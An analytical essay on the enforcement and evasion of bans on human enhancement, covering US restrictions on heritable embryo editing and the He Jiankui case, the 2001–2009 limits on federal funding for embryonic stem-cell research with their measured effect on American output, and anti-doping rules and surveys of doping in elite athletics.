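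In the United States, the barrier to editing the genes of future children is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA. The rider forbids the agency to spend money considering any application that involves an embryo with a heritable change, and the law treats such an application as not received, so no trial can lawfully begin. Privately funded editing in the laboratory remains legal, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Jewish World Review. Congress has to renew the rider each year, so it could lapse without a vote to repeal it.

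Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark for *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for debate. It has done so with very little coercion, since no inspector searches clinics for edited embryos and scientists may publish what they like. Private contracts also help. The Broad Institute, where scientists developed newer and more precise forms of CRISPR, forbids licensees from using its technology for human germline modification in its written licences, although non-profit institutions don't need a written licence for internal research.

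The halt also withholds a possible way to prevent genetic disease, though most couples who risk passing one on can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would offer something new mainly to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders which estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be more such couples elsewhere, including about 200 in India who would pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease.

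Those figures leave out couples for whom testing works in theory but fails in practice. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes one such couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra. Nicole carries a mutation that causes growths in the gut and often cancer. Repeated rounds of IVF gave them one healthy embryo, and she miscarried. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, would eventually offer editing to couples like this if it proves safe. But the leading methods inject CRISPR before anyone can tell which embryos carry the mutation, so doctors would have to edit the healthy ones too.

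### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, broke the halt in 2018. He chose CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. People who inherit two copies of a version that lacks 32 letters of DNA strongly resist infection, and he wanted to give children the same resistance.

Through an HIV support group, he recruited couples in which the man had the virus and the woman did not. His team washed the sperm, an established precaution that already protects the mother and the embryo. They injected a single sperm into each egg and then injected CRISPR. Several days later, they took a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. By his own account, he transferred eleven embryos in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins. She gave birth in the autumn of 2018.

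The edits did not give either girl the intended protective version of the CCR5 gene. One had new, untested changes in both copies, while the other kept one normal copy and probably gained no resistance. The data also contained signs of mosaicism, in which cells in the same embryo differ genetically. This remains one of the hardest problems in the field. A laboratory can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo, so a good result in those cells does not rule out harmful changes in the rest. In 2020 the American science and medicine academies and Britain's Royal Society wrote that it was "difficult to envision" a test that could check every cell before a pregnancy.

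He worked in secret but told some American scientists, among them Stephen Quake of Stanford, his former adviser, and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who objected by email. None of them warned the public. His university said it had been unaware, and a court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents. The work became public when a journalist found his trial in a Chinese registry, just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. He then released videos announcing the births and defended the work at the summit.

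In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended a channel for reporting such work confidentially, which might have helped in He Jiankui's case. It also proposed reviewing its recommendations after three years but had published no assessment by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

Chinese guidelines had forbidden what He Jiankui did but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with a general offence, illegal medical practice. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The case also confirmed that another woman had given birth to a third edited child. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most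 serious cases. After He's release the government let him open a new laboratory, but it watches his work closely and restricts his travel, according to Core Memory.

The children are now seven or eight years old. He Jiankui has said they are healthy and live normally with their parents, but the Chinese authorities have kept their identities secret, and no independent doctor has published an examination of them. If they have harmful mutations, the effects might appear only later, or in their own children.

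This is the best evidence so far for Kurzweil's prediction that bans push research underground. A scientist hid forbidden work and did it less safely than open review would have allowed. But the case is also evidence that little research has gone underground. IVF clinics and CRISPR are both common, yet the only known breach is one team that produced three children, and the world learned of it within weeks of the first births. It was exposed early partly by luck, because He Jiankui wanted recognition and had prepared a publicity campaign. A clinic working only for fees could stay hidden longer.

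### Calls for a moratorium

In a statement quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit judged the risks too great for clinical trials but said it was time to define a responsible pathway towards them. Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others went further, calling in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing while supporting laboratory research and somatic treatment. Zhang and Charpentier called for this restraint even though they had helped to develop CRISPR and could have gained from heritable editing.

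In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two professional societies for gene and cell therapy, one American and one international, went further and called for a ten-year moratorium. Undark reports their estimate that the research needed to understand the risks would "take much more than a decade". At a meeting in Berkeley the following month, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, suggested going to a foreign country to implant edited embryos and said that with enough money it could probably be done in 12 to 24 months. Berry was estimating how soon somebody could start a pregnancy, not how soon anyone would know whether it was safe.

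The three bodies represent people who develop somatic treatments, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that field. Macintosh makes the same observation about scientists who opposed germline editing in 2015. This interest helps explain why part of the industry would ask for a halt, but it does not make the three bodies' estimate wrong. The moratorium has no legal force, so its influence depends on whether scientists refuse to work for companies that ignore it and investors refuse to fund them.

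### Companies that look abroad

Unlike He Jiankui, the companies that want to edit embryos discuss their plans publicly. Lucas Harrington, co-founder of the San Francisco company Preventive, told a radio interviewer that people had been "burying our head in the sand" about the subject (Michigan Public, 2025). Some companies have considered jurisdiction shopping, which means openly moving work to a country where it is legal or unregulated. A clinic operating openly abroad is exposed to the host country's regulators and to criticism from other scientists, unlike a hidden laboratory.

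A New York doctor, John Zhang, has already avoided American regulators once by going abroad for a related procedure. Mitochondrial replacement moves the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. In 2016 Zhang announced the birth of a boy from an embryo his team had transferred in Mexico, outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The transfer took place in 2015, before Congress first passed the rider, which now blocks the procedure in the United States because daughters pass on the donor's mitochondria. In 2017 the FDA warned Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the United States.

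No company has done the same with an edited embryo, as far as anyone has reported, but three American start-ups attracted attention in 2025.

Preventive has the most money. It raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI head Sam Altman, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Katherine Long of the Wall Street Journal said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive was exploring work in other countries, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. She could not find out how this would work. Long also reported that executives had privately mentioned a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would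 not bring a baby to term until research had shown the technology to be safe.

Bootstrap Bio was more open about enhancement. On its website, the company asked why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". Bloomberg reported that it planned human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* interprets these as pregnancies with edited embryos, but Undark describes a plan to test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose rules on clinical studies. Neither happened, and the company closed at the end of 2025 because it could not raise more money, according to its founder, Chase Denecke.

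Manhattan Genomics lasted little longer. Its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, fell out over where the business should operate. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Hysolli traced the break to an entity that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, while Tie called it a matter of corporate governance. The company stopped work at the end of 2025 and, by Tie's account, returned its capital to investors. In March 2026 Tie founded a successor, Origin Genomics, which promised at its launch to operate only in the United States. NPR visited its New York laboratory that September and found it testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, which is legal. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the rider. She has also suggested getting around the federal barrier through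 state "right to try" laws, which let some patients use treatments that the FDA has not approved.

By late October 2026, two of the three start-ups had closed without publishing a scientific breakthrough, and neither Preventive nor Origin had announced a pregnancy. No regulator had closed any of them. The legal barrier still mattered, because it made the business hard to finance. Hysolli thinks regulatory uncertainty may hold back investment, and 凤凰网 quotes a partner at the venture firm LongGame who said that ethical problems made his firm unwilling to invest soon. Denecke said that few investors understood the technology or how it could make money. A halt that works through investors is mild, but a few rich people who do not care about a quick return could undermine it.

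Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley who strongly opposes these companies, says with regret that nobody can stop them. Two had already stopped when he said this, but for reasons that might not affect a better-run company, and the field is still receiving money. Nucleus Genomics, whose backers include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, is paying for germline editing research at Columbia University and hopes to sell editing one day. It already sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics, with predictions of eye colour, baldness and IQ. Parents who want a cleverer child can therefore try screening legally, even if its predictions are poor. This probably reduces the pressure to lift the ban on editing, but it also allows a form of selection for enhancement that is not banned.

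### Parents who evade a ban, and their children

Macintosh expects national bans to fail because people who want children go to great lengths to have them. As evidence, she cites Americans who travel to other states for surrogacy because their own states prohibit it, and foreigners who go abroad because their countries forbid surrogacy or donated eggs and sperm. If the United States banned heritable editing, she argues, Americans could travel to China or elsewhere for it and raise the children at home.

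Macintosh then argues that a ban would harm those children. Many people who argue for prohibition portray edited people as manufactured products or as a future ruling class that will oppress everyone else. She thinks such claims draw on psychological essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden essence that makes them what they are. In her view, the objections produce stereotypes, and predictions of social division encourage people to envy and mistreat the children. She concludes that education would prevent abuses more safely and effectively than a ban.

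One detail of her argument now looks weaker, because China, the destination she names, imprisoned He and then made such work a specific crime. No parents are yet known to have travelled to any country for editing. But her prediction assumes that the technique has become reasonably safe, which has not happened. Surrogacy and egg donation attract travellers because they work, and her prediction would be tested if somebody showed that editing works too. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that countries will diverge at that point, although they now agree that heritable editing should not proceed. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" next.

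The surrogacy comparison also leaves out the size of the market. If only a dozen American births a year have a strong medical case, few clinics would open abroad to serve them. But Berry concluded from the same figures that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement", in the words of one of his slides in Berkeley. If he is right, demand depends on whether editing can raise traits such as intelligence. Large numbers of genes and the environment influence these traits, so changing a few genes may do little. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, considers present attempts to enhance such traits very unsound. A method that worked would give many more parents a reason to travel, and bans that have held while editing offered them little could fail quickly.

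There is almost no evidence about stigma. As far as anyone knows, the three Chinese children have not suffered public abuse, but their anonymity protects them, and their need for it gives Macintosh's worry some support. It is less clear that prohibition causes the hostility. People might fear or envy enhanced children at least as much if the practice were legal and only the rich could afford it. A ban can avoid punishing the child by penalizing the doctor, as China's law does. Macintosh's argument is a good reason to write bans this way and to protect the children's privacy, but a weaker reason to have no ban.

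### The warning about American leadership

The law professor I. Glenn Cohen and the biologist Eli Adashi warned in *Science* in 2016, soon after Congress first passed the rider, that "the United States is ceding its leadership in this arena to other nations", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Scientists Argue the US Ban on Human Gene Editing Will Leave It Behind*.

This did not happen in the laboratory, at least not soon. In 2017 a team from the United States, South Korea and China injected CRISPR into eggs together with sperm from a man who carried a mutation for a dangerous heart condition. Macintosh reports that the team found no mutation in 42 of 58 embryos, or 72.4%, compared with 47.4% of untreated embryos. Only one of the 42 was a mosaic. Other scientists later questioned whether all of those embryos had repaired the gene, since some might have lost a piece of the chromosome and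 only appeared healthy. The experiment was still among the leading ones of its time, and Americans took part while the rider was in force.

American scientists also developed base editing and prime editing, which change DNA without cutting both strands. The rider does not restrict somatic medicine, where the FDA approved its first CRISPR treatment in 2023 and doctors in Philadelphia later treated a baby with an editor made for him alone. No study has measured the rider's effect on American standing, as researchers have done for the limits on embryonic stem-cell funding between 2001 and 2009. The United States might have been further ahead without the rider.

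The first gene-edited children were born in China, but the Chinese government treated the editing as a crime. China gained no industry from the work, and the three births led to no treatment that other countries lack.

Cohen and Adashi have a stronger case with mitochondrial replacement. Britain legalised it under licence in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight babies born after the procedure. American clinics still cannot offer it, and Origin Genomics says it would do so only if the law changed. The United States did give up a lead it might have had, but to another democracy, which regulated the treatment more permissively and monitored the results.

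## US limits on embryonic stem-cell funding, 2001 to 2009

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cells that scientists had already derived. Any laboratory could still make and study new cells with private or state money. Because the decision affected one country and one narrow field, economists could later compare that field with similar ones and estimate how far the United States fell behind.

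Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old. They can keep multiplying in a laboratory and develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to study disease and grow replacement tissue. The cells grown from one embryo form a "line", which laboratories can share for years. Creating a line destroys the embryo, and people who think an embryo has the moral status of a human being regard this as killing.

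### The terms of the decision

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem-cell lines in 1998. He relied on money from the biotechnology company Geron, because Congress had barred federal spending on research that destroys embryos. That ban, the Dickey Amendment, is a spending rider Congress has renewed every year since 1996. The Clinton administration's lawyers concluded that the government could still fund work on a line if somebody else had paid to derive it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited applications on that basis in 2000, but the Bush administration froze them before NIH had made any grants.

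Bush's decision released the first federal money for embryonic stem-cell research. It was restrictive only compared with what scientists had expected under Clinton's guidelines and what some foreign governments allowed.

According to Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, more than sixty lines qualified at first, but the figures in Owen-Smith and McCormick's *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (2006) imply that laboratories could obtain only about 22. Scientists had grown most of the eligible lines on mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients. Laboratories that also worked on newer lines had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from anything the government paid for. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources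 from other things. The policy burdened researchers, but the government could enforce it without monitoring private laboratories or punishing scientists.

Kheriaty, who opposes public funding for embryonic stem-cell research, thinks the policy combined scientific opportunity with a serious ethical commitment. Its purpose was to avoid using taxpayers' money to encourage the destruction of more embryos, and it could succeed at that even if American scientists published less.

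### Measuring the shortfall

The American share of world science was already shrinking, so simply counting American papers before and after 2001 would be misleading. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) therefore compared stem cells with RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both in 1998, and experts considered them similarly important. The government had placed no special limits on RNA interference, and the techniques differ so much that scientists could not easily switch from one to the other.

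They began with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from an NIH report of June 2001, and 51 on RNA interference. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the later papers that cited these works and sorted them by the country of the author responsible for correspondence. Their regression adjusts for the age and prominence of each founding paper, but in essence it estimates this ratio:

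R = (US ÷ foreign papers on stem cells) ÷ (US ÷ foreign papers on RNA interference)

If R is 1, Americans did as well against foreign scientists in stem cells as they did in RNA interference.

| Year | R | Statistically different from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.64 | Weakly |
| 2000 | 0.89 | No |
| 2001 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 2002 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 2003 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 2004 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2005 | 0.74 | Yes |
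| 2006 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 2007 | 0.79 | No |

American output averaged 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40%.

The August decision can't explain most of the drop in 2001, because a paper in this field takes roughly six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute that drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and they acknowledge that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research in the early years. The early estimates are also less reliable because they rest on few papers, as the low figure for 1999 suggests. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the recovery is uncertain too, because the margin of error for that year runs from about half the expected level to a fifth above it.

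Furman and colleagues also made other comparisons. Measured against papers from the same journals as the founding stem-cell papers, the US shortfall was 46% in 2002 and 2003 and about 22% afterwards. Measured against research on adult and animal stem cells, it was 36% in 2002 and 2003 and then disappeared. Furman and colleagues give the second result little weight because scientists could move easily between the two kinds of stem-cell work. But Americans who moved into adult and animal stem-cell research would have raised US output there, which should have made the measured shortfall larger. Perhaps the controversy discouraged Americans from working on stem cells of every kind. Or American stem-cell science may have been falling behind for other reasons, in which case the comparison with RNA interference overstates the policy's effect.

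### How American scientists recovered

Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities published about 33% less than expected over the period, while those at other American institutions published 46% less. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost fully. The others recovered only partly.

Private money probably explains much of this difference. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it from donors by 2006. The institute kept its embryonic work apart from federally funded research. Less famous universities had fewer rich donors and depended more on federal grants.

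Collaboration with foreign researchers also helped. Papers written only by Americans fell furthest behind, while those with foreign co-authors fell behind in 2001 but not in later years. State funding mostly came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005, more than a year after American output had begun to rebound.

All of this happened openly and lawfully, so it is not evidence for the prediction that restricted research goes underground. It does support Kurzweil's broader point that researchers find ways around a limit, at least when the limit applies to only one source of money.

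### Output, share and leadership

A country loses output when its scientists publish less than they otherwise would have. It loses share when its fraction of the world's papers falls, which can happen even while it publishes more. It loses leadership only when another country overtakes it in the amount or quality of research. People who warn about falling behind often treat these as the same loss.

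The United States produced less research on human embryonic stem cells than it might have, and a smaller share of the total. Levine (2008) compared how often each country's scientists cited the founding papers in stem cells and RNA interference, to find countries that did better or worse in stem cells than their record in RNA interference would suggest. Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* describes a similar comparison of 16 countries, in which Americans wrote 36% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 47% in RNA interference and 46% in molecular biology. These figures fit the estimates by Furman and colleagues fairly well. If Americans would otherwise have written 47% of the papers, the average shortfall in those estimates would have cut their share to about 27% in 2002 and 2003, and to about 39% from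 2004 to 2007.

Owen-Smith and McCormick searched 1,392 articles published from November 1998 to the end of 2004 and kept the 132 that had used or derived human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, foreign scientists published significantly more than Americans, though this compares one country with the rest of the world combined. The American papers also appeared in more influential journals, whose articles received about 16 citations on average, compared with 9 for the journals that published foreign work and 12 for those that published international collaborations. Owen-Smith and McCormick caution that the foreign average includes Chinese and Korean journals in which established Western scientists would rarely publish.

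American institutions were still entering the field in 2004, when they made up 21 of the 50 institutions that published their first paper on these cells. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or derived a line that NIH had not approved. The approved lines may have been good enough for most purposes, or the projects that needed other lines may never have happened. Owen-Smith and McCormick nevertheless expected American influence to decline if federal policy did not change.

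Some later evidence supported their view. In *The Race Is On*, DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues (2012) found that American publication slowed relative to that of foreign laboratories between 2008 and 2010, then declined in the last year of that period. But President Obama had lifted Bush's limits in March 2009, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. And the first clinical trial of a treatment made from these cells began in the United States, where Geron treated its first patient in October 2010.

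### The countries and states that moved in

The table uses counts by Furman and colleagues to show which countries gained. It gives the number of papers citing the founding works from each of the nine leading foreign countries for every 100 from the United States.

| Country | Stem cells, to 2001 | Stem cells, 2002–2007 | RNA interference, 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 28 | 29 | 10 |
| Israel | 10 | 22 | under 4 |
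| Japan | 10 | 21 | 18 |
| Germany | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| China | under 8 | 11 | 14 |
| South Korea | under 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Australia | 14 | 10 | under 4 |
| Canada | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Singapore | under 8 | 7 | under 4 |

Seven of these nine countries were democracies, and they produced about 86% of the group's stem-cell papers after 2001. China did slightly worse relative to the United States in stem cells than in RNA interference, where the US had imposed no such limits. This is only a count of papers, but it shows no sign that the US limits favoured China.

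Britain was the strongest competitor, though it had been almost as strong before Bush's decision. A British scientist needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority for any research on a human embryo and may not keep the embryo alive beyond 14 days. In January 2001 Parliament extended the permitted purposes to include research on serious diseases. Britain did well even though it regulated both private and public laboratories, which the United States did not. Its scientists had clear rules and could get public money.

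Singapore pursued embryonic stem-cell research as industrial policy. Its government built a biomedical research park, Biopolis, which opened in 2003, and the country attracted foreign scientists such as Alan Colman, who had worked on the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Singapore, which one party has governed since independence, is the clearest case of a less democratic state benefiting from the US limits, but its research output remained small. Furman and colleagues also note that foreign governments generally spent much less on this research than was available in the United States.

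South Korea seemed for a time to have taken the lead. Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University claimed in *Science* in 2004 that he had derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that he had made eleven lines matched to individual patients. His university found that he had fabricated the results, and the journal retracted both papers in January 2006. A Korean court later gave him a suspended prison sentence for embezzlement and for illegally buying human eggs. While people believed him, his work was among the best reasons to fear that the United States had lost its lead. In any field, governments that judge a rival's progress by its announcements can wrongly conclude that they have fallen behind.

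The largest new funder was California, where voters in November 2004 approved borrowing $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years. That was about $300 million a year, compared with the roughly $24 million a year the federal government was spending on human embryonic stem cells, although California also funded other kinds of stem-cell work. Lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that Bush's policy increased funding worldwide by mobilising states, companies and donors. California's vote makes this plausible, but the shortfall in papers from 2001 to 2003 shows that replacement money can take years to have an effect.

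### What a complete ban might have done

A national ban would have cut off private donations and state grants, the two main domestic means of recovery, and possibly collaboration abroad, so it would probably have caused a larger and longer shortfall than the funding limit did. Some scientists might have emigrated, which few had reason to do while they could raise money at home. The recovery after 2003 is therefore poor evidence that a country could ban a technology and soon catch up, and the American lead under a funding limit doesn't prove that a ban would have preserved it.

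A worldwide ban would have had different effects, because no foreign laboratory could lawfully have gained from American restraint. The US experience from 2001 to 2009 did not test such a ban, but it suggests that withholding public money is a weak way to stop research that private donors are eager to support, even if it is enough to slow that research.

### The pause of January 2026

Obama's order let NIH fund research on newer stem-cell lines, although the Dickey Amendment still bars NIH from paying to derive them. On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped approving additional lines while it considered whether researchers still needed them (NIH, 2026). Scientists can still use federal money for research on the 503 lines already approved. NIH took comments until 24 April and does not appear to have announced a decision.

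This restriction will probably hinder research much less than Bush's did, at least while the existing lines remain eligible. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that he had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his laboratory and Thomson's did the same with human cells. These "induced pluripotent" cells require no embryo. NIH's spending on embryonic cells has been roughly level since 2019, while its spending on induced cells has grown. It last approved a new embryonic line in December 2023. It has asked scientists to identify the research for which embryonic cells remain the gold standard and that could not continue without them.

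## The ban on performance-enhancing drugs in sport

Athletes have taken drugs to improve their performance for more than a century, and sports bodies have tried to stop them for nearly as long. The international athletics federation banned doping, the use of forbidden drugs or methods, in 1928, but had no way to test for it. Olympic drug testing began in 1968. The ban on doping is probably the longest-running attempt to suppress human enhancement. Thousands of people have the means and a strong motive to break it, and researchers have tried to measure how many do.

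### How sport enforces the ban

Sports bodies and governments founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999. It maintains a code that nearly all Olympic sports follow, and each year it publishes a list of prohibited substances and methods. WADA can add a substance that meets two of three conditions: it can improve performance, it may endanger health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". WADA can therefore forbid a drug that is safe. An athlete who needs a listed drug to treat an illness can apply for an exemption, so in principle the rules separate treatment from enhancement.

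Officials collect urine and blood at competitions and, without warning, at athletes' homes and training grounds. Athletes are responsible for any banned substance the laboratory finds, even if they took it by accident. Leading athletes must report where they will be so that officials can test them by surprise. According to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Americans in the highest risk group must name one hour every day when a tester can find them. Three missed tests or reporting failures within twelve months count as a violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive.

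Since 2009 WADA has also used the athlete biological passport to detect doping indirectly. The passport records an athlete's blood values over several years and compares each new sample with the range expected for that person. An abnormal value can lead experts to conclude that the athlete doped, even if no laboratory found a drug. According to *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping*, a first offence can bring a ban of up to four years and a second a ban for life.

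In 2023 laboratories analysed 238,827 samples from athletes in Olympic sports, and 1,373 (0.57%) were positive, according to The Sports Examiner. Sanctions across all sports rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 2,005 in 2023, and WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, called the rise in violations "a positive sign that the system is catching more violators". But sanctions would also rise if more athletes doped. The share of positive tests is also a poor measure of how common doping is, because laboratories set their tests to avoid false positives and so miss some doping. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* adds that some doping is detectable only for a very short time.

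### A survey that protects the people who confess

Athletes who admit doping risk their careers, so many will falsely deny it on an ordinary questionnaire. In 2011 WADA commissioned a survey designed to avoid this. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, 2018).

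Each athlete took a tablet computer and thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on one of the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past twelve months by using a prohibited substance or method. The tablet recorded the answer, "yes" or "no", and how long the athlete took to give it. Nobody else knew which question the athlete had answered, so a "yes" did not incriminate them.

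The researchers could still estimate the total. Suppose 300 athletes take part. About a third of all birthdays fall on the first ten days of a month, so about 100 athletes answer the birthday question and 200 the doping question. If 130 say yes, about 50 of those answers should come from the birthday question, since half of all people are born in the first half of the year. The other 80 must come from the 200 athletes who answered about doping, which gives an estimate of 40%. In general,

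estimated doping rate = (share answering yes − (1 − p) ÷ 2) ÷ p

where p is the chance of getting the doping question, which was 0.671 in this survey.

| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated past-year doping (95% interval) | 43.6% (39.4–47.9%) | 57.1% (52.4–61.8%) |
| Estimate without the fastest 30% or more of responders | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Positive tests at the event | 2 of 440 (0.5%) | 24 of 670 (3.6%) |

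Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest responders as a check, because people in a hurry might have kept pressing "yes" without reading. They then concluded that at least 30% of the athletes in Daegu and 45% of those in Doha had doped. The survey found far more doping than the tests did, but the two measure different things. A test detects what is in the body on one day, whereas the survey covered a year, including months of training. An athlete who had stopped doping before the championships could pass an accurate test and still truthfully answer yes.

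The results took six years to appear in a journal. According to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017), the study came out in August 2017 only after a lawyer had negotiated an agreement with WADA and the athletics federation. A newspaper and a committee of the British Parliament had already made parts of it public. Organisations that enforce a ban have an interest in not publicising how often people break it, though that doesn't make the high estimates correct.

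### The dispute over the estimates

Andrea Petróczi, a co-author of the first survey, later came to doubt its estimates. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) analysed a second survey from the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and were asked only how many were true. The estimates of past-year doping were much lower with this method, at 21.2% in Daegu (interval 9.7 to 32.7%) and 10.6% in Doha (interval 1.8 to 19.4%). The analysis also indicated that about 32% of athletes in Daegu had not followed the instructions.

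Their main objection to the first survey is that athletes may have avoided the doping question by answering the birthday question instead. If everybody had done so, half would have said yes and the formula would have returned 50% however many athletes had doped. Both high estimates are suspiciously close to that figure. Birthdays may also have caused another error, because officials in countries that register few births often write down 1 January when they don't know the date. An athlete who thought of a relative with such a birthday would have gone to the harmless question and had to answer yes.

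The second error is probably too small to explain the disagreement. About 22% of the athletes in Daegu would have had to think of someone with a 1 January birthday for this error alone to turn a true rate of 21.2% into an estimate of 43.6%. In Doha, the share would have had to be about 41%.

The surveys' results on supplements also give a strong reason to distrust the low estimates. In Doha, both surveys asked about vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide. The first survey put past-year use at 70.1%, close to what other research on elite athletes has found, but the second put it at 8.6%. The lower figure is hardly believable, since Petróczi and colleagues report that about 37% of athletes selected for doping control declared supplements taken in the few days before the test. They suggest that athletes may have misunderstood the question. The 70.1%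 also counts against the idea that most athletes in Doha ignored the instructions, because doing so would have pulled the supplement figure towards 50% as well.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the second survey made people count true statements in their heads, and that anyone who forgot one would lower the estimate. When they allowed for this, the same answers implied doping rates of at least 36.7% in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha. Their model fits the three sets of answers about as well as Petróczi's overall, though it fits the Daegu answers worse. The second survey could therefore fit either a low or a high rate, depending on why people miscounted.

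Other evidence mostly points lower. Blood samples from 569 endurance athletes in Daegu suggested that 18% had used blood doping, which raises the amount of oxygen the blood can carry, but that figure excludes other kinds of doping. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that had used this kind of protected question and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in samples covering several sports had doped in the past year (interval 8.9 to 21.1%). Several of its researchers, including Petróczi, had also worked on *Hidden figures*. Most of the studies were European, and some covered regional or even school athletes, who have less to gain from doping than a world finalist.

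A past-year doping rate between 14% and 44% seems plausible for elite athletes, at least in 2011. The ban has not stopped doping, and tests catch only a small part of it. Kurzweil's prediction that bans drive activity underground therefore has much better support here than in the gene-editing case. However, even by the highest estimate for Daegu, most athletes there had not doped in the past year.

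Nobody ran such a survey before the ban, so the ban's total effect is unknown. The women's world records in the shot put and discus are some evidence that enforcement has had an effect. They date from 1987 and 1988, before surprise testing outside competitions became common, and today's throwers still can't match them despite better training and equipment. The most likely explanation is that athletes then used more drugs than athletes can use now without being caught.

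### The Russian state programme

In Russia, the people responsible for enforcing the ban helped athletes break it. In December 2014, a German television documentary featured testimony from Yuliya Stepanova, a Russian runner, and her husband Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency. Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of Moscow's testing laboratory, gave a much fuller account in 2016. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in or benefited from the scheme between 2011 and 2015. The sports ministry told the laboratory which positive results to report as negative. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials secretly swapped athletes' urine for clean samples with the help of the security service. The Russian government has denied that it ran a doping programme.

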